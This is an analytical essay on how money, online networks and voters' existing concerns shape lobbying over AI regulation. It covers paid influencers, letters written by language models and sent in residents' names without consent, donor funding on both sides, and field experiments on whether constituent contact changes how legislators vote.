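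Most of the names appear to belong to real people, but it is less clear what those people thought they were supporting. Some advertisements asked them to help "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Another said that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support President Trump's call for a "national standard". Somebody who wanted strict national rules for AI could have signed up in good faith. Yet the letter the group gave supporters to send to legislators said "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer found that neither the group nor its affiliates had ever explained what the national standard should contain, though they had supported attempts to overturn state laws.

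Other advertisements openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules", so the list probably includes both people who agreed and people who barely understood. Nobody outside the group knows the proportions. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", but he has an interest in belittling it.

### Paid influencers

Build American AI also tried to reach people through influencers they already trusted. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Lorenz found out through an invitation from one agency, SM4, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, reproduces parts of the article.

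The sample script warned that China might get the speaker's personal data and her children's, and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who post about family life, one with 412,000 followers, published videos praising American AI. They labelled the videos as advertisements but did not name the AI industry group that paid for them, which is a milder deception than leaving the videos unlabelled.

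For the price of one such video, Build American AI could have added between 4,000 and 5,000 names to its list. The video adds no names, but it makes an industry's message sound like a mother's own worry. Walker's consultants sought the same effect when they recruited clergy to talk about tax returns.

In November 2026, Philip Dowdell tried to find out how common such arrangements were. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* explains his method. Certain shortened links on X carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, and briefly sent the reader's browser through a tracking site before it reached the article. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most of the posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did, and more than 80 influencers had promoted them.

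He had good reasons to connect the tracking site with Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Many of the links ended in tags that named the company as the source of the visitor. An older web address that WIRED traced to Urban Legend in 2022 had also sent readers through the site. Archived code from December 2023 contained a contract promising creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups.

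The links do not identify the client or show that an influencer received money for a particular post, and Dowdell writes that the influencers were "likely" paid. One post both disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. For most of the others, he inferred the client from who benefited. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, but Dowdell published his data, which others can check.

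The campaigns did not all serve the same interest. The most common themes were the Trump administration's position on chip sales to China and attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's main backers, so it seems unlikely that one funder paid for all of the campaigns. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI.

Two other investigations concerned chip exports. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), Johnston noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop advanced AI chips from going to China. Similar wording is weaker evidence of payment than a tracked link, because people also copy talking points for free. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026),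 Johnston traced a network of fake accounts to an Israeli influence operation. The accounts promoted the chipmaker Nvidia, but that does not prove Nvidia paid for them.

### Letters written by language models

Campaigners used to have to choose between letters that were easy to produce and letters that were convincing. A form letter takes almost no effort to send, but a legislator's staff can recognise the repeated text and treat a thousand copies as one message. A letter in someone's own words is more persuasive but takes some effort to write.

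A language model removes most of that effort. A campaign can give it a few arguments and a list of names, towns and occupations, and get back a different letter for each person. The letters can be angry or polite, and can mention the local hospital. If the model costs $10 per million words, a 300-word letter costs 0.3 cents. Getting a real person's agreement costs about a dollar, if Build American AI's advertising is a guide. An unscrupulous campaign can therefore save nearly all of its costs by sending the letters without getting anyone's agreement.

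The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether such letters would pass as genuine. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the other half. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would ignore anything obviously robotic, so they compared how often each kind of email received a reply.

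Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that legislators replied to AI-written and human-written emails at virtually identical rates on gun control and health policy. On education, the AI-written emails did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. A reply shows only that the office took the email seriously enough to answer, not that it changed a vote. But GPT-3, which wrote the emails, was crude by 2026 standards, so the method would presumably work better now. Some legislators told the researchers that they spotted fakes because the emails lacked local detail, or because they knew their districts well enough to recognise the names.

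In 2025, Idaho senators received emails, apparently from constituents, supporting school choice and the repeal of the grocery tax. Finney (2025) reports that when several senators asked the people named, including one senator's neighbour, those people said they had not sent the emails. Senator Blaylock supported both policies but told colleagues that the emails gave her "pause" about backing either that year, so the campaign may have lost a vote for its own cause. There is no evidence that AI wrote the emails.

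Some California cases do involve AI tools. The Los Angeles Times found that a platform called CiviClick had generated more than 20,000 comments against proposed clean air standards before a vote in June 2025, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). When the air regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, several said they had never written or authorised the comments.

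In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed coalition used another platform, Speak4, to send emails to members of the local air board. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails used people's names without their consent. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign that used residents' identities* (2026) notes that the coalition's backer, the Bay Area Council, has Chevron and other oil interests among its members. The Sierra Club's account is partisan, since the group supports stricter air rules and wants an investigation, but it relies on the two newspapers' reporting. Neither check showed what share of the messages lacked consent.

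None of these campaigns concerned an AI safety bill, but they show that the method has moved from experiment to ordinary lobbying. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes how congressional offices have begun using AI to sort their constituents' mail. A thoughtful letter is no longer a costly signal in Tufekci's sense.

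### The money behind AI safety campaigns

AI safety campaigns have wealthy backers too. Anthropic gave Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). These sums are much smaller than the $125 million or more that Leading the Future had raised when Build American AI announced its 500,000 supporters.

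Public First Action has presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer pointed out that its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion. A voter who joined that fight without knowing who was paying for it would have much the same complaint as someone who answered an advertisement saying "Congress must act now" and ended up on a list against regulation. A cynic could also cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger, since a company may profit from rules that its rivals find harder to follow. However, Anthropic has to obey the same rules, and its motives can't be determined from its donations alone.

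Several AI safety non-profits depend heavily on a few rich donors, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Their grants pay for staff and research, so they mainly support people who were already concerned about AI safety. This funding may explain how a small movement can afford to hire lobbyists and draft bills, but it is not evidence that the iron workers or parents' groups that supported SB 53 were paid to do so. However, most of the people investigating paid AI campaigns are critics of the industry, and they may have looked less hard at their own allies.

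Some support for regulation comes from people whose employer is on the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations lined up with Anthropic's side. Donating their own money shows more commitment than adding their names to a list for free, but these donors are well-paid insiders, so we can infer little from them about the wider public.

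The Washington Examiner opinion article *Stop Foreign Interests from Stealing America's AI Future*, which supports data centres, alleges that European billionaires and foundations put more than $39 million into a network of groups trying to block their construction in the United States. It calls the resulting opposition "manufactured" and relies on a report by the American Energy Institute.

Even if the total is right, it would not prove the accusation. The article does not report how much the groups spent on data centres, and it identifies no resident who was paid, misled or invented. To show that foreign money created the opposition, an investigator would have to find that the money arrived before local people objected, or that places without it stayed quiet. Otherwise, the money may have subsidised people who were already worried about their water and electricity bills.

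The industry is also paying for its side of the argument. Build American AI had about $50 million when it announced a data-centre campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Its plans included "grassroots engagement".

### Paid recruits can be real supporters

Advertising can tell people about a bill they would have opposed had they known about it. Unions, churches and environmental charities spend money to find members, and few people conclude that those members are fake. Many Americans presumably worried about China's progress in AI before Build American AI bought an advertisement about it. Money may have determined which worried people legislators heard from without creating the worry.

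Walker himself is cautious about what paid campaigns achieve. In *Participatory and policy impacts* (2014), he warns that companies often adopt practices because they believe in them, even when they are useless or harmful, so a large market for consultants does not prove that consultants win. He argues that paid campaigns depend on many of the same things citizens' groups do, including allies among officials and a convincing message.

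The campaigns he describes in his 2012 article had mixed results. Tobacco-related groups spent almost $47 million in California and defeated a cigarette tax at the ballot. Walmart recruited community leaders, which helped it open stores in Chicago and Washington but had not yet worked in New York. The film and television studios organised their employees into a network called Creative America to support SOPA and PIPA, and still lost. Their defeat suggests that crowds don't simply follow budgets, although Google, on the other side, also had plenty of money.

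A paid campaign can also hurt its sponsor if it is exposed. Lock and Seele showed people short descriptions of lobbying campaigns, and the participants considered organisations that astroturf barely trustworthy. Walker likewise found that the most deceptive strategies often backfire. Sponsors therefore have a practical reason to look for people who really agree with them, because those people will still agree when a reporter calls.

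The best evidence about Build American AI's list would be whether its members give time or money. The group told Axios that supporters were phoning congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters, but not making donations. Half a million names spread evenly over the 435 seats in the House of Representatives come to about 1,150 per district. If one in a hundred of those people called, each office would get eleven or twelve calls from real constituents, and whoever answered would have no easy way of knowing that an advertisement had prompted them.

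## The case that pressure only reveals what voters already care about

On the third view of political pressure, a campaign can do little more than show officials whether voters already care about an issue. A legislator whose office gets a dozen calls about an AI bill wants to know whether voters will remember her decision at the next election, and letters, calls and advertisements help her find out. If hardly anyone would change their vote over the bill, neither a clever hashtag nor $50 million will achieve much.

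This view can explain the defeat of SOPA and PIPA. Many uncommitted members of Congress presumably thought few voters cared about the rules for pirated films until the calls came in. The studios' network of employees couldn't send a similar message, because few people outside the industry were angry about piracy. The view may also explain why campaigns so often join causes that were winning anyway, because a group has the most to gain from going public when the public already agrees with it.

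Pressure that only reveals voters' concerns can still decide whether a bill becomes law. If a governor wrongly believes that nobody cares about the bill, a campaign that corrects the mistake may change the governor's decision. But on this view, the same campaign would fail if voters really were indifferent.

### Popularity and salience

The political scientist Ken Kollman developed the best-known version of this argument in *Outside Lobbying* (1998), a study of why interest groups in Washington appeal to the public. He distinguished a position's popularity (how many people hold it) from its salience (how much they care about it when they vote or act). According to McKissick's review of the book, Kollman expects policymakers to have a fairly clear idea of popularity, but salience is harder for them to judge and changes more over time.

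A politician can lose more votes by siding with the majority than with the minority if the minority cares more about the issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Suppose that 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over the issue. In a district of 100,000 voters with the same split, a politician would risk 660 votes by opposing regulation and 1,200 by supporting it. If she cared only about re-election, she would oppose regulation.

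She can get the 66% and the 12% from a poll. The 1% and the 10% are invented here, and she would have to guess them too. Asking people directly doesn't help much, because they can tell a pollster that an issue matters without giving anything up.

### Why costly signals are informative

An interest group has a reason to tell a legislator that voters are furious whether or not they are. *Exploiting Information Power*, a draft textbook chapter on lobbying, gives the example of civil engineers who recommend spending more on bridges. The engineers know what condition the bridges are in, but they would profit from the work even if the bridges were sound, so a legislator can learn little from their recommendation alone.

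Signals that require sacrifice, such as giving up a working day to attend a hearing, offer a way round this. The chapter calls this idea the "Pain Principle".

Some made-up numbers show how much difference the cost can make. A legislator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that many of her voters care about a bill. If they do, there is a 60% chance that her office will get 200 phone calls in a week. If they don't, there is only a 5% chance. After 200 calls, the probability that many voters care is

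0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75.

Now suppose she gets 200 one-click emails instead, with a 90% chance of this happening if voters care and an 80% chance if they don't. The same calculation gives 0.22, so the emails barely change her estimate.

Messages that take little effort can still be informative if there are enough of them, but the chapter recommends handwritten letters over form letters, and marches in bad weather over marches in sunshine. It also quotes a lobbyist who described phoning people, offering to write their letters for them, and using different stamps and envelopes so the letters would look unrelated. When a sponsor does that much of the work, the letters are almost no evidence of how strongly the senders feel.

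Paying for participation can therefore defeat its purpose, but only if officials notice. According to the chapter, members of Congress often phone a sample of the people who wrote to them and chat for a few minutes. The Idaho senators and California air regulators discovered the suspicious messages in much the same way.

### Kollman's interviews

Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policy makers, who worked on issues from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor. He compared the groups' positions and tactics with public opinion data.

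The comparison tested two older explanations of why groups go public. One is that they do it for internal reasons, such as recruiting members. The other is that public appeals are a cover for campaign donations and private favours. If either were right, groups with unpopular positions might go public as often as groups with popular ones. Kollman found that groups with popular positions went public more often. His earlier dissertation, *Outside lobbying* (1993), drew on more than 60 groups and found the same relationship, though with many exceptions.

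Kollman's interviews are good evidence about how groups choose their tactics, but weaker evidence about whether those tactics work. Groups may go public on popular issues because lawmakers listen to them, or just because popular causes attract volunteers more easily. Field experiments can test lawmakers' responses more directly. The interviews also predate cheap online mobilisation. When each letter needed a stamp, a group with few supporters had more reason to stay quiet.

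Only 12% of Americans want less regulation, so Kollman's theory suggests that the AI industry should avoid appealing to the public. Build American AI appealed to the public anyway. The group could be one of the exceptions, but its vaguer advertisements suggest that it was trying to present an unpopular position in a popular way. That would make the campaign consistent with the theory, but the theory would then predict less, because nearly every bill can be described in a way that most people like.

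### Can a campaign create salience?

McKissick identifies a more basic difficulty with Kollman's argument. Its formal version assumes that lobbying doesn't change how salient an issue already is. Kollman acknowledges that this is unrealistic. Groups often campaign because they want people to care more.

*Exploiting Information Power* describes a campaign in Hawaii in the early 1990s. The legislature had repealed a rule under which drivers who refused a breath test automatically lost their licences. Mothers Against Drunk Driving wanted a special session to restore the rule before the repeal took effect. It held an event at a war memorial on Memorial Day, with news cameras present and the phone numbers of the governor and the Senate president on a large sign. Most people in Hawaii presumably disliked drunk driving already, but they were much less likely to have been following the repeal, so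 the group had to draw their attention to it.

That case fits the third view easily because the campaign drew on a concern people already had. The "death panels" claim of 2009 is harder to fit. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president the year before, publicised a claim that President Obama's health bill would set up panels with the power to withhold treatment from elderly or disabled people. The provision would actually have paid doctors to discuss living wills with patients. A poll about a week later found that 86% of the public had heard of death panels and 30% believed in them. Members of Congress knew the claim was false, but the anger in the calls was real, and Congress dropped the provision.

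The effort of calling accurately signalled the callers' anger, but a false claim had produced that anger. An exaggerated warning that an AI bill "bans open source" could work the same way. Defenders of the third view can reply that people were already afraid of losing their medical care, and that no rumour could have made them equally angry about something they didn't value. This is plausible, but it still leaves campaigners a lot of influence, because they can choose which existing fear to connect to a bill, even if the connection is false.

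### How a threat can change a bill

Counting calls and letters can also miss pressure altogether. Wolton (2016), in *Lobbying, Inside and Out*, built a mathematical model in which inside lobbying influences a bill's content and outside lobbying influences its chance of becoming law. The model has a sponsor who wants a strong bill, an ally who wants the same, and an opponent who prefers no bill. A simplified version needs four quantities:

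- **b** is the bill's strength, from 0 (no change) to 1 (everything the sponsor wants).
- **p** is the chance that the bill passes if the opponent campaigns against it and the sponsor defends it.
- **k** is what it costs the sponsor to defend the bill alone. With an ally's help, she pays k/2.
- **c** is what it costs the opponent to campaign.

(In most of Wolton's formulas, p is the chance of defeat instead.)

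The sponsor first chooses b, the amount that the sponsor and the ally each gain, and the opponent loses, if the bill passes. The bill passes if the opponent doesn't campaign, and fails if the opponent campaigns and nobody defends it. Everyone pays for their own campaigning.

Let p = 0.6, k = 0.5 and c = 0.3, and suppose everyone knows these numbers. They are illustrative and do not come from Wolton. We solve the model by working backwards from the end.

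**Without an ally**, defending the bill is worth 0.6b − 0.5 to the sponsor, which is positive only if b is above about 0.83. She would abandon any weaker bill if the opponent campaigned. The opponent can therefore kill a weaker bill for 0.3, and will do so if it would lose more than that under the bill, so bills with b between 0.3 and about 0.83 have no chance of passing.

A stronger bill doesn't solve her problem. If she will defend it, the opponent expects to lose 0.6b + 0.3 by campaigning and b by doing nothing, so it campaigns whenever b is above 0.75. Even the full bill, b = 1, is then worth only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the sponsor. Her best choice is b = 0.3. The opponent would then lose exactly as much by campaigning as it would from the bill, and by assumption it stays quiet when the two losses are equal.

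Suppose the sponsor has an ally that can help defend the bill at a cost of 0.2 to itself. The ally will help if 0.6b is more than 0.2, meaning b is above about 0.33. The sponsor's own cost falls to 0.25, so she will defend any bill with b above about 0.42. The opponent can no longer expect her to give up, and campaigning is worthwhile only if b is above 0.75. The sponsor can therefore propose b = 0.75 and pass the bill without the opponent campaigning against it.

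| Bill proposed | Without an ally | Value to sponsor | With a credible ally | Value to sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | Passes with no campaign | 0.3 | Passes with no campaign | 0.3 |
| b = 0.75 | Opponent campaigns and sponsor gives up | 0 | Passes with no campaign | 0.75 |
| b = 1 | Opponent campaigns and sponsor defends | 0.1 | Opponent campaigns; sponsor and ally defend | 0.35 |

Nobody campaigns in either of the sponsor's best cases. The law is still two and a half times as strong with the ally as without it, although the ally never spends anything. The opponent also affects the law without acting, since the sponsor would propose b = 1 if there were no opponent. A researcher who measured pressure by counting calls and advertisements would record no pressure in either case.

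The example differs from Wolton's paper. In a similar case there, a sponsor who can't credibly defend a compromise proposes the full bill and fights. With these numbers that would be a mistake, because 0.1 is less than 0.3.

The cuts that SB 53's author accepted could be a compromise made under threat, or opponents could simply have made a good argument in a meeting. People rarely state the threat openly. *Exploiting Information Power* describes Paul Burstein's study of 66 congressional hearings, in which only about 2% of advocates mentioned possible political action by their members. Lawmakers may have understood the threats without hearing them, or there may have been few threats. Anyone can attribute a concession to the threat of a campaign that never happened, so that explanation needs support from drafts, emails or interviews with staff.

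### What changes when groups hide their strength

In Wolton's full model, each group knows what a public campaign would cost it, but the bill's sponsor doesn't. A strong opponent is one that can campaign cheaply, but weak opponents also want to appear strong. A strong opponent may therefore spend so much on inside lobbying that a weak one would find it too expensive to match. The sponsor then concludes that the opponent is strong and weakens the bill, and no public campaign follows.

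This works only when the strong opponent's campaign costs are in a middle range. If campaigning is very cheap for it, the sponsor would rather face a campaign than make the large concessions needed to prevent one. If campaigning costs it nearly as much as it would cost a weak group, proving its strength isn't worth the money. The sponsor then has to guess how strong the opponent is, and if she underestimates it, she proposes too strong a bill and faces a campaign.

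A loud campaign against a bill can therefore mean that the opponent failed to get the bill weakened earlier. In a summary of his research, Wolton (2016) writes that threats work when groups don't carry them out, while promises of support work only when groups keep them. A weak group that supports the bill may spend money on inside lobbying to "plead poverty", so that the sponsor compromises and doesn't rely on its help. A strong supporter encourages the sponsor to propose the full bill and then has to help defend it.

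In the worked example, the sponsor needs the ally to make a compromise believable, so the ally avoids that expense. Wolton instead assumes the sponsor can defend a compromise with a weak opponent alone, so a strong ally matters only if it persuades her to ask for more. The published version, Wolton's *Lobbying, inside and out* (2021), concludes that spending on inside lobbying tends to accompany compromises, while outside lobbying tends to accompany comprehensive reforms.

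The theory would help explain why influence and visible spending often don't match. Wolton notes that members of Congress and their staff ranked the 25 most powerful interest groups in 1999. Only 12 of them were among the top 25 for campaign contributions, and only four were among the top 25 for lobbying spending.

But the model doesn't show that voters are behind the threats. A group can have a low campaigning cost because thousands of people already care about its issue or because it has a few rich donors. Wolton defines a group's strength by its ability to raise money, and he had advertising in mind more than grassroots campaigns. The model is therefore also consistent with the view that money decides these fights.

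### What Americans want from AI policy

Support for stricter AI rules was broad in 2026. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. Even among Republicans, 61% wanted more regulation in Navigator Research's survey.

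In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That weakens the case for a campaign built on beating China. But the question compared goals within AI policy, and none of these figures shows how many people would vote on the issue. Someone could call human control extremely important and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

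Navigator Research comes closer to measuring priority. It found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it behind inflation and the economy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but people have many preferences about candidates and most don't decide their vote. Exit polls are better for identifying the issues that did.

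Voters who do care may also have trouble deciding whom to punish. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. An official has less to fear from worried voters who don't expect the other party to do better.

### How the wording of a poll matters

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He included only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join online may give badly distorted results. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said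 more good. The size of the gap varied with the question, but more people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

A "not sure" option may have a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Seven months later, AP-NORC's figures for the first three answers were 64%, 27% and 8%, which add up to 99%. Since the "too quickly" share was nearly identical, the undecided people in Pew's poll may be the kind who choose one of the other two answers when they have to pick.

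Wording made much more difference when pollsters asked about SB 1047 in 2024. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. About 70% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked about a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars on small start-ups. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The polls also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the Chamber's question was a strange description of the bill, which covered only the largest and most expensive models.

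Most of the respondents had probably never thought about SB 1047 and were reacting to the description they were given. This is a problem for Kollman's assumption that officials usually know what is popular. Officials could be confident that Californians were worried about AI, but not that they supported this bill. Each side could show the governor a poll in its favour, and he couldn't tell from the public's worry about AI which description voters would believe by the next election.

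### Where the three views disagree

The three views often explain the same event equally well. If a popular, well-funded campaign with many volunteers defeats a bill, supporters of each view can cite it as evidence. More informative cases separate money, participation and public opinion, such as an expensive campaign for an unpopular position or a large online protest about something most voters ignore.

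| Question | Online networks decide | Organised money decides | Voters' existing concerns decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do bills fail? | When a well-connected group feels threatened and reaches an undecided official in time | When they threaten an industry that can pay for lobbyists and a visible crowd | When officials expect that passing them would lose more votes than blocking them |
| Does spending or real participation matter more? | Real participation, even without much money or central leadership | Spending, because it can buy participation or a convincing imitation | Real participation, as evidence of how much other voters care |
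| Can an unpopular position win by outside lobbying? | Yes, if its supporters mobilise while most people aren't paying attention | Yes, if its sponsor spends enough and officials don't discount the result | Rarely, unless its supporters care much more than the majority does |

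## Whether lawmakers vote differently when constituents contact them

All three views assume that at least some lawmakers behave differently after hearing from constituents. Voting records alone can't show whether they do, because campaigners tend to contact lawmakers who are already wavering or sympathetic. A few researchers have therefore joined real campaigns and randomly chosen which lawmakers would get the messages.

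### Emails and phone calls that changed votes

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, ran an early experiment of this kind in New Hampshire with groups campaigning for a smoke-free workplace bill. Supporters emailed a random selection of legislators. Support for the bill was about 20 percentage points higher among those legislators than among the rest, although they received only about three emails each. Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints Bergan's conclusion, in which he calls the effect "substantial" and suggests that phone calls might work even better.

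New Hampshire's House has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, or one for every 3,500. Three emails from 3,500 people are proportionally equivalent to more than 800 from a California Senate district, which has nearly a million residents.

The second experiment used phone calls. In 2011 a health charity in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm rang constituents, told them about a boy who had killed himself after older pupils assaulted him, and connected those who agreed to help to their legislator's office.

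Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests this may be because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough. He found no clear difference by party, gender or how competitive the district was.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Michigan has only 148 legislators. If half got calls and half didn't, chance alone would typically produce a gap of seven or eight points between the two groups. Bergan and Cole reduced this problem by balancing the groups on party, past votes and other characteristics, and their result was statistically significant. But the sample is too small to distinguish a 12-point effect from one of five or 20 points.

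The callers were real constituents, but they rang because a paid firm had found them, told them what to ask for and connected the call. The Michigan study is therefore good evidence both that money matters and that real participation does. An online network could presumably get the same result without paying a firm if its members were willing to call.

### Whether supporters will write at all

In July 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, tested whether it could get its supporters to write to Parliament. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues analysed the results in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*. The test covered 119,362 people on the campaign's mailing list whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. The campaign emailed four-fifths of them a link to an online form for writing to their MP, and sent the rest nothing.

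Within three days, 3.4% of the people who got the email had used the form, compared with 0.1% of those who didn't get it. That came to about 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or nine or ten per MP. Traffic on Britain's most popular site for contacting MPs didn't fall, so most of these messages probably would not have been sent otherwise.

The campaign had also tried telling people that their MP disagreed with them, or that time was running out. Neither message made a difference on average, though previous donors were more likely to write when they learned that their MP disagreed. In a summary for general readers, Baron and colleagues conclude that asking people mattered more than how the campaign asked.

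Recruitment also works between strangers. Page and Ruebeck's *Reaching across the aisle* (2023) gave people in an online survey the chance to email Congress about climate change. Seeing an invitation from a Democrat who had already emailed raised the share who did so by 5.8 percentage points among liberals and 2.1 among conservatives. Everyone in the experiment already believed that humans cause climate change. Bennett and Segerberg's networks would need this kind of person-to-person recruitment, which seems to work best among people who already agree politically.

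If the 500,000 people on Build American AI's list responded at the People's Vote rate, they would send about 17,000 emails, or 39 for each member of the House of Representatives. The real number could be much lower, since people who had signed up to stop Brexit probably cared more than people who clicked on an advertisement about China. The British study measured only whether supporters wrote, not whether MPs changed their votes, and Parliament never approved a second referendum.

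### What lobbyists' expertise achieved

Lobbyists often describe their work as giving busy legislators information. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists to test whether that information changes legislators' positions.

The first experiment took place in a Southern state in 2016, with 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators briefed some of them in person on bills chosen at random. A nonpartisan legislative staffer gave others the same information. Camp and colleagues then counted how often legislators co-sponsored the bills. The other three experiments, in a Northern state, covered about 200 legislators each. A college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed them research on education funding, and the researchers checked whether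 the legislators tweeted their support.

| Experiment | Support without the briefing | Support after lobbyist's briefing | Estimated effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Education funding, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Education funding, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The staff member's briefings increased co-sponsorship by an estimated 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with anything from a two-point fall to a ten-point rise. The unadjusted increase was larger, from 16.3% of bills to 26.7%, but two popular bills had ended up disproportionately in the briefed group by chance. Camp and colleagues still conclude that information works when it comes from a trusted colleague, relying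 partly on an earlier experiment with the same staff member that found an increase of about five points. They may well be right, but the new data alone wouldn't establish it.

These results don't contradict Bergan's, because the lobbyists offered facts about a policy, whereas Bergan's callers showed that voters in the district cared about a bill. Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan (2020), in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on legislators but calls from constituents may have persuaded some.

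These experiments also don't show that inside lobbying is useless. The lobbyists arrived when the bills were mostly in final form, and the three Northern experiments left out legislative leaders. This kind of study would not measure the effect of a lobbyist who gets a clause removed in committee. The setting may also matter. In another experiment that Camp and colleagues describe, a lobbyist changed legislators' public positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol.

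Money can also help people get meetings. Kalla and Broockman had a political organisation request meetings with 191 congressional offices and tell a random subset that the people attending were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment did not measure what donors could achieve with this access. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015), Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, compared campaign donations with constituent contact and found no significant effect of donations on policy. Contact seemed to matter more, but this was not an experiment, and constituents may have written most about bills that were already doing well.

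### When more messages stop helping

Sending ten thousand emails now costs a campaign about as much as sending a hundred, and language models have made it cheap to word each one differently. Cluverius (2017) argues in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that because extra messages cost so little, legislators no longer learn much from the number they receive and instead consider whether they trust the sender. In a survey of state legislators, he found that more messages made no difference on high-profile issues and made legislators less responsive on low-profile ones.

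This seems to conflict with the Michigan result, where calls helped even though anti-bullying was a low-profile issue. Both findings could be true if legislators take the first few messages as a sign that someone in the district cares, but attribute hundreds of identical ones to software. Legislators may also misreport in surveys what influences them, so the Michigan votes deserve more weight.

Cluverius, who once worked for a company that sold such software, told the Public Affairs Council that legislators already have experts to explain policy and want to hear how a bill would affect the person writing. This could favour opponents of AI safety laws, such as a programmer who can describe the model she might have to stop sharing, because supporters can't describe a catastrophe that a law will have prevented.

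Mass campaigns may still work indirectly, by drawing in legislators. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of federal agencies, found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a proposed rule when advocacy groups mobilised the public, and that coalitions with more legislators behind them were more successful. It found little evidence that the public campaigns directly raised a coalition's chances of success.

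### Whom politicians hear from

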